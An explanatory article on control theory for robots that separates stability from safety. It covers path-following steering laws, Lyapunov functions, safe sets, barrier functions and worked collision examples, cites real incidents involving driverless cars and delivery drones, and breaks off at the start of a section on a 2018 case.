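# Stability and safety in robot control: why a stable path follower can still collide

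## Path followers and what it means for one to be stable

A robot controller is the software that turns measurements into commands for the robot's motors and steering. In control theory, the mathematical and engineering study of such systems, a controller's stability is distinct from its safety. Loosely, a controller is stable if it brings the robot back to its path or resting state after a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a patch of gravel. It is safe if the robot never enters a hazardous state, such as contact with an obstacle. Stability has had a mathematical theory since the 1890s, but a proof that a robot returns to its path does not necessarily show that it will avoid obstacles. That depends on what the proof establishes and what it assumes.

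### A robot on a line

A small wheeled robot that steers like a car has to drive along a straight line on a floor. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with the commands it receives, determine how it will move next. Three numbers are enough here, two coordinates for its position and one angle for its heading. The controller computes a steering angle from the state, the robot moves a little, the sensors measure the new state, and the cycle repeats, often about twenty times a second. The robot and its controller form a closed loop, because each measured state is used to choose the next steering angle. Stability here is a property of the closed loop and not of the robot alone, since the same robot can settle on the line under one controller and weave ever more widely under another.

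A path follower is a controller that steers a robot onto a given path and keeps it there. A separate program, the planner, usually supplies the path. In the simplest arrangement, the speed is constant and the follower sets only the steering angle, so it has no real control over how far along the path the robot is, as Gupta and Srinivasa point out in *PID Control*.

That leaves two errors. *APIKS* (2025), a description of a software framework for automated driving, defines them in the usual way: cross-track error is the sideways deviation from the planned path, and heading error is the angle between the vehicle's orientation and the desired direction. Both need a sign. Let the cross-track error e be positive when the robot is to the left of the path, and the heading error ψ be positive when the robot points to the left of the path's direction. If the nearest point of the path is (x_r, y_r)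 and the path runs in the direction θ_r there, then for a robot at (x, y)

e = −sin θ_r · (x − x_r) + cos θ_r · (y − y_r).

For a line along the x-axis this is just e = y. The rate at which e changes is the sideways part of the robot's velocity. For a point on the robot that moves in the direction of its heading at speed v, Choudhury, in *Lyapunov Stability*, gives this rate as

de/dt = v sin ψ.

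A robot pointing along the line stays at a constant distance e from it, and one pointing straight at the line approaches it at full speed. Steering changes e only indirectly, by changing the robot's direction of travel.

### The steering law of a desert-race car

In October 2005 a driverless Volkswagen called Stanley, built by a team at Stanford University, won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race across the desert. In *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) ran Stanley's steering law on a one-tenth-scale car. They describe it as one of a family of geometric controllers that remain widely used because they are simple and need little computation.

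The law rests on a choice of where to measure the error. Put the measuring point at the centre of the front axle. If the tyres do not slip, that point moves wherever the front wheels point, whatever the body of the car is doing. Let φ be the steering angle, positive to the left. The front wheels then make an angle ψ + φ with the path, and the rate of the cross-track error at the front axle is

de/dt = v sin(ψ + φ).

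Now choose φ in two parts. The first, −ψ, cancels the heading error and turns the wheels parallel to the path. The second turns them further, towards the path, by an angle that grows with the error:

φ = −ψ − arctan(ke/v).

The gain k is a positive constant, in units of 1/s, that the designer picks. Dividing by v makes the correction gentler at high speed. Saeed and colleagues write the same law with plus signs because they measure the path's position and direction from the vehicle rather than the vehicle's from the path.

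Putting this φ into the rate equation removes ψ altogether and leaves de/dt = −v sin(arctan(ke/v)). Since the sine of arctan z is z/√(1 + z²), the result is

de/dt = −ke / √(1 + (ke/v)²).

When the robot is close to the path, so that ke is small beside v, the square root is nearly 1 and the equation is close to de/dt = −ke. The solution of this simplified equation is e(t) = e(0)·exp(−kt), so the error shrinks by the same fraction every second. For a robot with v = 1 metre per second and k = 1 per second, an error of 10 centimetres shrinks at 9.95 centimetres per second, compared with 10 in the simplified equation, and about half a centimetre remains after three seconds. When the robot is far from the path, the right-hand side approaches −v (or +v on the other side), because the front wheels point almost straight at the path and the robot approaches it at nearly its full driving speed. For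 the same robot, an error of 10 metres shrinks at 0.995 metres per second.

The error also never changes sign in this model. Its rate of change is zero at e = 0, so a robot that starts to the left of the line approaches it without crossing. Real steering takes time to respond, so a car can cross the line and swing back.

The heading has dropped out of the equation, but it also lines up with the path. For a car with distance L between its axles, the heading error ψ on a straight path changes at the rate (v/L) sin φ. Once e is near zero, the steering angle φ is close to −ψ, so this rate is close to −(v/L) sin ψ and the body of the car swings into line behind its front wheels. The exception is a robot that starts facing exactly backwards, because the law would then require a steering angle of 180 degrees, which no car can reach.

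### Stable, asymptotically stable, exponentially stable

An equilibrium is a state in which all the rates of change are zero, so a system that starts there stays there. For the path follower, the equilibrium is e = 0 with the heading aligned. The robot still drives at speed v in this state, but its errors stay at zero.

Stability describes what happens near an equilibrium. In the form that Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, sets out for students at MIT, and written here for the cross-track error, the definition runs: the equilibrium e = 0 is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

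|e(0)| < δ implies |e(t)| < ε for all later times t.

The tolerance ε is chosen first and can be any positive distance, however small, such as one centimetre from the line. The equilibrium is stable if, for every ε, there is a starting distance δ such that a robot starting within δ stays within ε forever. If some ε has no such δ, the equilibrium is unstable. For the follower above, δ = ε always works because the error never grows. In other systems, δ may have to be much smaller than ε because the state can move away before it comes back.

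This definition does not require the error to disappear. Lecture notes from Paris Descartes give the example of a ball in a parabola-shaped well. Without friction, a ball released near the bottom rolls back and forth forever and never climbs higher than where it started, so the bottom is stable even though the ball never settles there. With friction, the ball converges to the bottom, which is then asymptotically stable, meaning that it is stable and every motion that starts close enough converges to it over time. A ball balanced on top of a dome is also in equilibrium, but that equilibrium is unstable.

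The first half of the definition is needed because a state can converge to an equilibrium and still move far away from it first. Tedrake gives the example of a state that moves round a circle of radius 1, always in the same direction, at a rate sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle from a marked point. The rate is zero at the marked point, so the point is an equilibrium, and every motion on the circle ends there. But a state that starts just past the mark has to travel the whole way round to get back, and it passes through the point opposite the equilibrium however small the first displacement was. Tedrake shows that a well-known controller for swinging a pendulum up to the vertical has the same defect, and that a second controller has to take over near the top.

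Asymptotic stability does not specify how fast a system converges. The system dx/dt = −x³ converges to zero, but if it starts at x = 1, about a tenth of its error remains after 50 seconds, and convergence keeps slowing. Exponential stability adds a rate: the distance from equilibrium stays below C·exp(−αt), where C and α are positive constants (in the strict form, C is proportional to the size of the initial error). The system dx/dt = −x meets that condition. The path follower does too if its starting error is limited to some distance E. It then converges at least as fast as exp(−ct), where c = k/√(1 + (kE/v)²). No single c works for all starting distances, because a robot with a top speed cannot close arbitrarily large gaps at a rate proportional to their size.

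The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to it. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior*, the online companion to a standard control textbook, uses the same definition. For a marble released from rest in a bowl with friction, the region extends to the rim, and a marble that starts beyond the rim falls to the floor. For the equilibrium at zero in Tedrake's example dx/dt = −x + x³, the region is the interval between −1 and 1, so x shrinks to zero if it starts at 0.9 but grows without limit if it starts at 1.1. Asymptotic stability doesn't determine the size of this region, which may be tiny. These definitions have counterparts for whole regions of states, which become important in deciding whether a safe system has to be stable.

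### Lyapunov's test

Often nobody can solve a closed loop's equations to find out whether it is stable. Even the follower's equation, which is about as simple as a nonlinear equation gets, can be integrated to give time as a function of error, but this yields no simple formula for error as a function of time. Simulation is an alternative, but it can test only some starting points. Choudhury asks students how many they should check, and what about the ones in between.

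The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round both difficulties in a doctoral thesis of 1892, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*. The idea, as lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, summarise it, is that a system which keeps losing energy must be stable, and that the "energy" need not be physical energy. Any suitable function of the state will serve. Such a function V is a Lyapunov function, and it has to pass a short list of conditions, which Tedrake states for an equilibrium at x = 0 of a system dx/dt = f(x):

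- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else in some region around it.
- If V never increases along any motion in that region, the equilibrium is stable.
- If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- If V falls at a rate of at least αV for some positive α, the convergence is exponential (for a V that grows like the square of the distance, as the ones below do).

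The test can be applied without computing any trajectories. By the chain rule, the rate of change of V along a motion is the slope of V multiplied by f(x), and both are known at every state. If the test's inequality holds throughout a region of states, the conclusion applies to every motion that stays in that region.

A short argument shows that the conditions imply stability. For any tolerance ε, we can choose a positive value c so low that the part of the region around the equilibrium where V is at most c lies within ε of the equilibrium. Since V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, V is below c everywhere within some smaller distance δ. A motion that starts within δ therefore starts with V below c, and because V cannot rise, the motion stays within ε.

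For the path follower the function V = e²/2 is enough. It is zero on the path and positive off it. Its rate of change is e multiplied by de/dt:

dV/dt = −ke² / √(1 + (ke/v)²).

The numerator is positive whenever e is not zero, and the square root is always positive, so V strictly decreases whenever the robot is off the path. This makes the cross-track error asymptotically stable. The inequality holds for every e, and V grows without bound as e does. Tedrake lists these as the extra conditions for a global result, so in this model the region of attraction includes every starting distance.

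Few cases are this simple. For a pendulum with friction, the natural choice of V is its mechanical energy, which falls at a rate proportional to the square of the angular speed. Gupta and Srinivasa write in their slides that this rate is strictly negative, which is not quite right, because it is zero when the pendulum is momentarily still at the end of each swing. Tedrake deals with this by using a theorem of LaSalle's, which in effect allows V to stop decreasing in some states as long as the system cannot remain in them. The pendulum cannot stay still at the end of a swing, so it moves again and keeps losing energy.

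The same issue comes up in a second controller for the car, which Gupta and Srinivasa derive by running the method backwards. They start from a certificate that anyone can check, the Lyapunov function V = k₁e²/2 + ψ²/2, which contains both errors. They then solve for the steering angle that makes dV/dt equal to −k₂ψ². This derivative is zero whenever the robot is parallel to the path, however far away it is. But if the robot is off the path, their steering law turns it towards the path at once, so it does not stay parallel, and LaSalle's argument applies again.

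A Lyapunov function may prove stability for only some starting states. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the choice V = x²/2 gives dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is negative between −1 and 1 (except at zero) and positive outside that interval, so the proof holds only inside it. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore recommends stating the domain, assumptions and kind of convergence with every stability claim.

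### What the follower's proof uses

The proof that the path follower is stable uses only a path, a model of motion and a gain k greater than zero. The path serves only to define where e is zero. In the model, the front axle moves exactly where the wheels point, the wheels turn to any commanded angle instantly, the speed is constant and the measurement of e is perfect.

The model is the most fragile of the three. The small car that Saeed and colleagues drove cannot steer beyond about 30 degrees, and its steering responds with a time constant of 0.16 seconds. With this law it followed its planned paths to within 3 to 5 centimetres (root mean square) on a laboratory track. That is good for a corridor 67 centimetres wide, but under the theorem the error would go to zero. The original Stanley needed extra damping terms to cope with delay and the inertia of the steering column. In simulations that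 included the limit on steering angle, its basic controller still converged at 10 and 40 metres per second from a wide range of errors and headings. This is encouraging, although simulation has the gap that Choudhury describes.

The proof depends little on the size of the gain. In Saeed and colleagues' implementation, the software passed the steering law a speed of zero in every cycle, so the formula used a built-in minimum of 0.1 metres per second in place of v. At the 0.3 metres per second they commanded in simulation, the equations above imply a correction near the path three times as fast as the nominal gain of 0.8 would give. The argument with V = e²/2 still holds, because it needs only a correction with the right sign.

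None of these inputs describes an obstacle. In practice, other parts of the software handle obstacles. Stanley's planner accounted for rocks and fence posts when it chose a trajectory, and the steering controller then followed that trajectory. In Saeed and colleagues' system, too, the planner gives the controller only a path. The student-scale car in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) uses Stanley's law as its main lane-keeping method and has a separate obstacle response with higher priority. The function V = e²/2 measures distance from the line, and it falls at the same rate whether or not there is a wall beside the line.

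## What it means for a robot to be safe

The mathematics can account for a wall only if safety is defined separately from stability. In everyday use, safety means freedom from harm, which nobody can write directly as an equation. Control theorists therefore use the narrower requirement that the robot never enter a hazardous state.

### From harm to an unsafe set

Engineers who design machinery use a definition between the two. ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes how harm comes about. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface or a heavy load. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within reach of the hazard, and harm is the injury that may follow. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human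 Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk combines the severity of the possible harm with its probability.

Control theorists group the hazardous states into an "unsafe set" and require that the robot never enter it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the traditional meaning of physical safety in robotics. The hazardous state might be a car colliding, a humanoid falling or an arm pushing too hard against a human partner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) starts from safety as freedom from harm and then expresses it as inequalities on the state. If two aircraft flying in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the inequality is that their distance in metres minus 30 is at least zero. At any instant this either holds or fails, so a proof has a definite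 condition to establish.

Defining safety as staying out of an unsafe set leaves out severity and probability. A robot that brushes a wall at walking pace and one that hits it at full speed have both entered the set, and the definition doesn't rank them. Contact is also not always harmful. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that many useful tasks need a robot to touch a person, and that a robot which only avoids contact may stop too often for anyone to work with it. One partial fix is to include in the unsafe set only contacts whose force F exceeds a limit F_max, so that the quantity to keep positive is 1 − F/F_max. The limit depends on the person and the part of the body, so a robot working near a premature infant's head would need separate evidence for its limit. Pagliarani and colleagues also note that controllers designed to yield on contact usually come with guarantees about stability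 or energy, which do not directly bound injury.

Other omissions are harder to fix. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaves a blanket on a space heater. Positions and speeds can't distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones, because the state variables don't include the allergy or what a heater is for. The narrow definition also leaves out deliberate misuse and the possibility that people feel unsafe near a robot that never touches them. For a small car and a wall, though, it covers most of what people want to prevent.

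### A robot driving at a wall

The constraint set consists of all states outside the unsafe set. For a robot that drives straight at a wall, these are the states in which the robot has not hit the wall. Let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it. The constraint is d ≥ 0, whatever the speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) subtracts a physical margin from the distance, so d = 0 means that the margin has run out, not that the robot has touched the wall. The same convention is convenient here.

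Suppose that the robot drives at 2 metres per second and that its brakes can slow it by at most a = 1 metre per second in every second. It needs v/a = 2 seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2 = 1 metre per second, so it covers

v²/(2a) = 2 metres.

At 1.5 metres from the wall, the robot touches nothing and satisfies the constraint, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Under full braking it reaches the wall after one second, still moving at 1 metre per second. Without braking it would hit the wall after 0.75 seconds at full speed, with four times the kinetic energy, but both crashes count the same under the definition. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 4 metres per second the robot needs 8 metres to stop.

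A safe set leaves such doomed states out. It is a part of the constraint set in which the system can be kept for all future time. For this robot the largest safe set contains every state with

d ≥ v²/(2a)

if the robot is moving towards the wall, and every state with d ≥ 0 if it is standing still or moving away. Derajić derives the same set. Control theorists call the largest possible safe set the viability kernel, and here it is small enough to work out by hand. With more state variables and irregular obstacles, somebody usually has to compute it numerically.

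A particular controller may not keep the robot safe from every state in which the robot could stop in time. Suppose a controller never brakes harder than 0.5 metres per second squared, perhaps to protect a load. At 2 metres per second, it needs 4 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 3 metres away, the robot could still stop in time by braking harder, but not under this controller. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety, in this sense, is a property of the closed loop, and that the size and shape of the safe set depend on the controller.

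In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Throughout the dive it satisfied the constraint of not touching the ground, though it was heading for a crash. An automatic system detected that a collision was close, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system has to act while recovery is still possible, so it can't rely on checking whether the aircraft has already hit something.

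### Forward invariance

The property that makes a safe set useful is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if no motion that starts inside it ever leaves it. In the form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use for a closed loop with state x and a set C,

x(0) in C implies x(t) in C for all later times t.

If every motion that starts in C stays in C, and C contains no unsafe state, then those motions are safe forever. The constraint set itself usually doesn't meet the first condition. For example, the robot at 1.5 metres is inside the constraint set but leaves it a second later.

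Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems*, state safety in terms of two sets, one where motions may start and one that they must never reach. Their example shows how forward invariance enters even when neither the starting set nor the constraint set has it. Take the system

dx₁/dt = −10x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁,

let motions start anywhere in the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and let the states with x₂ > 2 be unsafe. The disc is not forward invariant, since a motion from its top point runs out to about x₁ = −3.2. The constraint set x₂ ≤ 2 is not forward invariant either, because at the point (5, 2) the motion is heading upwards. But the quantity x₁²/10 + x₂² never changes along any motion. The region where it is at most 1 is an ellipse that contains the whole disc, and no motion leaves it. The highest point of the ellipse is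 at x₂ = 1, well short of the unsafe states, so the system is safe. Much of the work in a safety proof goes into finding an intermediate set of this kind.

To check that a set is forward invariant, we only need to check the motion at its edge, which must not point outward. A motion is continuous, so it can leave the set only by crossing the edge. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published this condition in 1942 in a paper in German, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

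To write this as a formula, describe the set by a function h that is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. (Nagumo's own function has the opposite sign, and the corresponding theorem in the paper asks for motion strictly inward.) In the modern version that Ames and colleagues give, the set is forward invariant exactly when

dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

Like Lyapunov's test for stability, this test needs only the slope of h and the equations of motion. It is valid only if the slope of h is nonzero everywhere on the edge. Suppose we describe the wall by h = d³ instead of h = d. The two functions have the same sign everywhere, but the rate of change of d³ is 3d² times that of d. At the wall, where d = 0, the rate of change of d³ is therefore zero however fast the robot is moving, so a robot that drives straight through the wall would pass the test.

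Applied to the braking robot, Nagumo's condition separates the two sets at once. On the edge of the constraint set, d = 0 and the distance changes at the rate −v. This is negative for any robot still moving towards the wall, and no braking command can change it at that instant. For the safe set, take h = d − v²/(2a). If the robot brakes at a rate b, then v falls at the rate b and

dh/dt = −v + vb/a.

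Full braking, b = a, makes this zero, so the robot moves along the edge of the safe set and comes to rest at the wall. Any gentler braking makes it negative, so on the edge, only full braking keeps the robot in the safe set.

### Barrier functions

A function h used in this way is called a barrier function. According to Ames and colleagues, later mathematicians and engineers rediscovered Nagumo's condition several times. One rediscovery came in the 2000s, when researchers introduced barrier certificates to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

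A condition that applies only on the edge of the set is awkward as a rule for a controller. Derajić points out that it doesn't restrict the command anywhere else, so the system may approach the edge at full speed. If the controller updates twenty times a second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 10 centimetres between measurements. It could be 5 centimetres from the wall at one measurement, where the condition doesn't yet apply, and hit the wall before the next. Extending the condition to require dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set would be far too strict, because with h = d the robot could never get closer to the wall than it already is.

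The modern barrier condition lies between these two:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that is zero at zero and strictly increasing. Well inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, and on the edge the inequality becomes Nagumo's. In the plain reading that Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, give, h may decrease inside the set but not on its boundary. The inequality also has a meaning outside the set, where h is negative and has to rise, and this bears on whether a safe system must in some sense be stable.

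The simplest case is a robot whose speed can be commanded directly, so that it takes up any new speed at once. Let h be the distance d to the wall, and let α(h) = h per second. The distance changes at the rate −v, so the barrier condition reads

v ≤ d per second.

The speed limit is 2 metres per second at 2 metres from the wall, 1 metre per second at 1 metre, and 10 centimetres per second at 10 centimetres. A robot that always drives at the limit follows dd/dt = −d, the same equation as the simplified path follower with a gain of 1 per second. If it starts 2 metres away, it is about 10 centimetres from the wall after three seconds, and it never reaches the wall. A robot that starts at the same distance but drives more slowly stays further away.

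A designer who finds this too cautious can choose α(h) = γh with a larger γ. With γ = 5 per second, the robot is allowed to travel at 2 metres per second until it is 40 centimetres from the wall. The update rate limits how large γ can safely be. At 20 updates per second and γ = 20 per second, the robot is allowed to cover the whole remaining distance in one cycle, and with a larger γ it could hit the wall.

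This rule and the braking example both give a limit of 2 metres per second at 2 metres, but they are different rules. At 3 metres, this rule allows 3 metres per second, and a robot that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared would need 4.5 metres to stop from that speed. The distance d alone is a good barrier function only if the robot's speed responds immediately to commands. If the command sets the acceleration instead, it does not appear in the rate of change of d, a difficulty that Derajić discusses for position-based barriers in general.

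The function h = d − v²/(2a) avoids the problem because it contains the speed. With α(h) = h per second again, the barrier condition turns into a minimum braking rate:

b ≥ a(1 − h/v),

with h in metres and v in metres per second. At 2 metres per second, the robot need not brake at all when it is 4 metres from the wall. At 3 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 2 metres at full strength. Everywhere in the safe set, some braking rate within the robot's limits satisfies the condition. This is what makes h a control barrier function: at each state, at least one available command keeps dh/dt at or above −α(h). An ordinary barrier function certifies a closed loop that already exists, whereas a control barrier function shows which commands a controller may choose from. A safety filter uses it to check another controller's command and to change that command only as far as the inequality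 requires.

Ames and colleagues also state a converse. If a controller can keep a closed and bounded set forward invariant, and h describes the set and has a nonzero slope everywhere on its edge, then h is a control barrier function on that set for some α. Under these assumptions, the condition does not rule out any set that a controller could keep safe. Like the follower's stability proof, these results apply to a model of the robot. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model, for example if the brakes deliver 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1.

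### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists had made a similar distinction for programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what must be proved to show that a program with several processes running at once is correct into two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that one process never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program finishes. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that both words came from Petri nets, an older way of modelling such systems, where they have different formal meanings.

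*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the popular distinction between safety, meaning that "bad" things never happen, and liveness, meaning that "good" things eventually do. If a run of the system violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. No finite stretch of a run can rule out a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. For example, "the robot never touches the wall" is a safety property, and a single contact violates it. "The robot converges to its path" is a liveness property, so a robot that is 10 metres off its path after an hour could still satisfy it.

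Safety and stability are independent. A robot that starts in a safe place and never moves meets the safety condition. So does one that stops permanently in front of an obstacle, which can happen with the goal-seeking safety filters that Reis and Aguiar study.

Where does stability belong? Ames and colleagues class asymptotic stability as a liveness property, on the ground that the system eventually reaches its equilibrium, and class invariance as a safety property. Reis and Aguiar repeat the classification. It is a handy way to explain why control theory, with its long attention to stability, had comparatively little to offer on safety. Taken literally it is only half right. (The follower's error also never quite reaches zero, but "gets as close as one likes and stays there" would serve just as well.)

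Asymptotic stability requires motions that start near an equilibrium both to stay close to it and to converge to it. The frictionless ball and Tedrake's motion round a circle showed that neither property implies the other. In *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Tan and Platzer (2020) write both properties in a formal logic so that a computer can check the proofs. The formula for staying close contains the safety statement that every motion starting within δ of the equilibrium remains within ε of it at all times. Only the formula for convergence requires a liveness argument. Maghenem and Sanfelice start from safety and note that Lyapunov stability amounts to their two-set kind of safety for a sequence of shrinking sets.

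Stability as a whole does not fit Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property, because they define a property by looking at one run at a time, while stability requires, for every ε, a δ that works for all runs that start within it. But once ε and δ are fixed, the remaining statement does fit. A run that starts within δ violates it the moment its error reaches ε, and later convergence cannot undo the violation. It therefore seems fair to call this half of the definition "safety-type", since a stability proof guarantees that the error in such a run will never reach ε.

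Stability limits the robot's distance from the path. Suppose the robot is a point and a wall runs parallel to the line, 20 centimetres to its left. With ε set to 20 centimetres, stability guarantees some δ such that a robot starting within δ of the line never touches the wall. For the path follower, δ is also 20 centimetres, though in another stable system it might be a millimetre. If the wall is moved to 5 centimetres from the line, the closed loop is just as stable, but a robot starting 10 centimetres to the left would be on the far side of the wall.

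## Why a stable path follower can still collide

The follower's stability proof is the same wherever the wall stands, yet it is tempting to treat the proof as a guarantee against crashing. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The closed loop is asymptotically stable, so the robot converges to its path.
2. The path is safe, meaning that no point on it lies in the unsafe set.
3. Therefore the robot is safe.

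Yu gives a version of this argument in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, a chapter of an open textbook from Clemson University. An asymptotically stable system approaches its equilibrium and stays there, so Yu writes that if the equilibrium is safe, "the system will be safe in finite time".

Read literally, that is nearly right. Suppose the path clears every obstacle by at least a distance r. The error converges to zero, so after some time T it stays below r, and from then on the robot can't touch anything. If the error follows de/dt = −ke, this time is

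T = ln(e(0)/r) / k.

For a robot that starts 2 metres off the path, with r = 0.5 metres and k = 0.5 per second, T is about 2.8 seconds. If the path touches the edge of an obstacle, r is zero and there may be no such time. But the result covers only what happens after T. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, "safe from some moment on" is a liveness property, whereas the third step claims a safety property. Yu's formal definition, later in the chapter, uses the stricter requirement of forward invariance. Yu also warns that methods based on stability may not handle sudden obstacles and moving objects.

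In some systems, stability does ensure safety. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, counts stability as one of several notions of safety and gives the example of an oven that should settle at 200 degrees Fahrenheit and must never reach 400. With El Mabsout's controller, the gap between the actual and desired temperatures obeys the same equation as the robot's error, so it shrinks without changing sign. An oven that starts at room temperature therefore stays between room temperature and 200 degrees, where every temperature is harmless. But if someone sets the target to 450 degrees and the heater is strong enough, the same controller converges just as reliably to a temperature that damages the oven.

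The oven has one variable, and its dangerous temperatures are all above a sensible target. A robot on a floor lacks this protection because an obstacle may be on the path itself or anywhere between the path and the robot's starting point.

### Two collisions

Think of the robot as a point that starts 2 metres to the left of a straight path. It moves forward along the path at 1 metre per second while its error follows de/dt = −ke. After x metres of forward travel the error in metres is

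e = 2·exp(−kx),

with k in units of 1/s. This uses the simplified error equation, but the full steering law produces exactly the same curve on the floor, because under both the robot loses ke/v metres of error for every metre forward. The only difference is that the robot takes longer to cover the first part of the curve.

In the first collision, a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre stands on the path, with its centre 10 metres ahead of the robot. A robot with k = 0.5 per second is only 2 centimetres off the path when it reaches the front of the pillar, so it hits the pillar almost head-on. A robot with k = 0.05 per second is still 1.2 metres off the path when it draws level with the pillar's centre, and it clears the pillar by 21 centimetres. The same Lyapunov function, V = e²/2, proves that both robots are asymptotically stable. Any robot with a gain above about 0.069 per second returns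 to the path too soon and hits the pillar, while any with a lower gain gets past.

Faster convergence causes this crash. The second step of the argument is false here because the path runs through the pillar, so a better follower steers the robot more accurately into it. The slow robot misses the pillar by luck, since its controller has no information about the pillar either.

In the second collision, the planner supplies a clear path, but the robot hits an obstacle while converging to it. The obstacle has a radius of 0.5 metres, and its centre is 2 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, on the side where the robot starts. Its nearest edge is half a metre from the path. With k = 0.5 per second, the robot's curve runs through the obstacle and would be 0.74 metres off the path when level with the obstacle's centre. The robot makes contact before that, after about 1.5 seconds, when it is 0.94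 metres off the path. V falls throughout and is down by 78 per cent at contact.

In this case the first two steps are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid even with a good path. The robot hit the obstacle while approaching the path. A stable system can also crash by overshooting the path, but that did not happen here. A robot that started within half a metre of the path would have missed the obstacle, because its error never grows. Proofs that use stability to establish safety build on this fact.

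Can the designer avoid the problem by choosing the right gain? In the second example, gains between about 0.14 and 0.73 per second lead to a collision. Slower robots pass outside the obstacle, and faster ones cut in between it and the path. But if the same obstacle stands 10 metres ahead instead of 2, the slow robot hits it and the others miss:

| Gain k (per second) | Pillar on the path, 10 m ahead | Obstacle 1 m to the side, 2 m ahead | Obstacle 1 m to the side, 10 m ahead |
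|--|--|--|--|
| 0.05 | misses by 0.21 m | misses by 0.31 m | hits |
| 0.5 | hits | hits | misses by 0.49 m |
| 1 | hits | misses by 0.20 m | misses by 0.50 m |

None of these three gains avoids all three obstacles. A gain of 0.02 per second would avoid them, but only because the robot is still 1.6 metres from its path after 10 metres. The designer would need to know where the obstacles are to pick that value on purpose.

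### Obstacles that move or appear

If obstacles can move, the unsafe set changes with time, so a safe path can become unsafe. Suppose a robot follows its path exactly at 1 metre per second. A cart with a radius of 0.5 metres approaches from the side at 0.5 metres per second, heading for a point on the path 10 metres ahead of the robot. The cart starts 5 metres from that point, so both would reach it after 10 seconds, and they collide about half a second before that. The cross-track error and V are both zero throughout.

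A robot 2 metres further along the same path would have missed the cart by 39 centimetres. Whether the robot hits the cart depends on where it is along the path at each moment, and a follower that only steers does not control that.

A planner can allow for moving obstacles by predicting where they will go, but the robot can still collide with them if the prediction is wrong. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. Waymo recalled the software and filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The report lists the risk as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's future motion.

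A stationary obstacle can also be new. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) reproduces the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, and at 06:58 they saw no obstacles. A construction crew raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00. The first drone hit it at 09:49. The second left the delivery centre seven minutes later, at 09:56, and hit the crane at 09:58.

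There is fairly good evidence that the drones were flying where they were supposed to. The planned altitude was about 200 feet above the ground, and the second drone's flight data showed it at about that height until it suddenly descended beside the crane. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reported that the first drone was also about 200 feet up when its recording stopped, 150 feet west of the crane. According to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, Amazon said its own review found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology.

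However, the planned altitude of about 200 feet does not quite match the crane operator's estimates, which put the top of the crane at about 197 feet and the collisions at 150 to 165 feet. A drone flying level at exactly 200 feet would have passed just over the crane. The mismatch may mean little, because all these figures are approximate. But the NTSB's factual account gives neither a sideways deviation from the route nor a probable cause, and it does not establish how accurately the drones were following the route.

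### Mountain View, 2018

In the Amazon case, the route had been safe a few hours earlier. A path can also be wrong from the start because the software that produces it misreads the road. A car's lane-keeping system, for example, follows a path that comes largely from camera images of painted lines. Akshay Phatak, a Tesla engineer, testified in 2023 that the company's system will follow lane lines where they are clearly marked. The Washington Post obtained the testimony, which the AI Incident Database carries.

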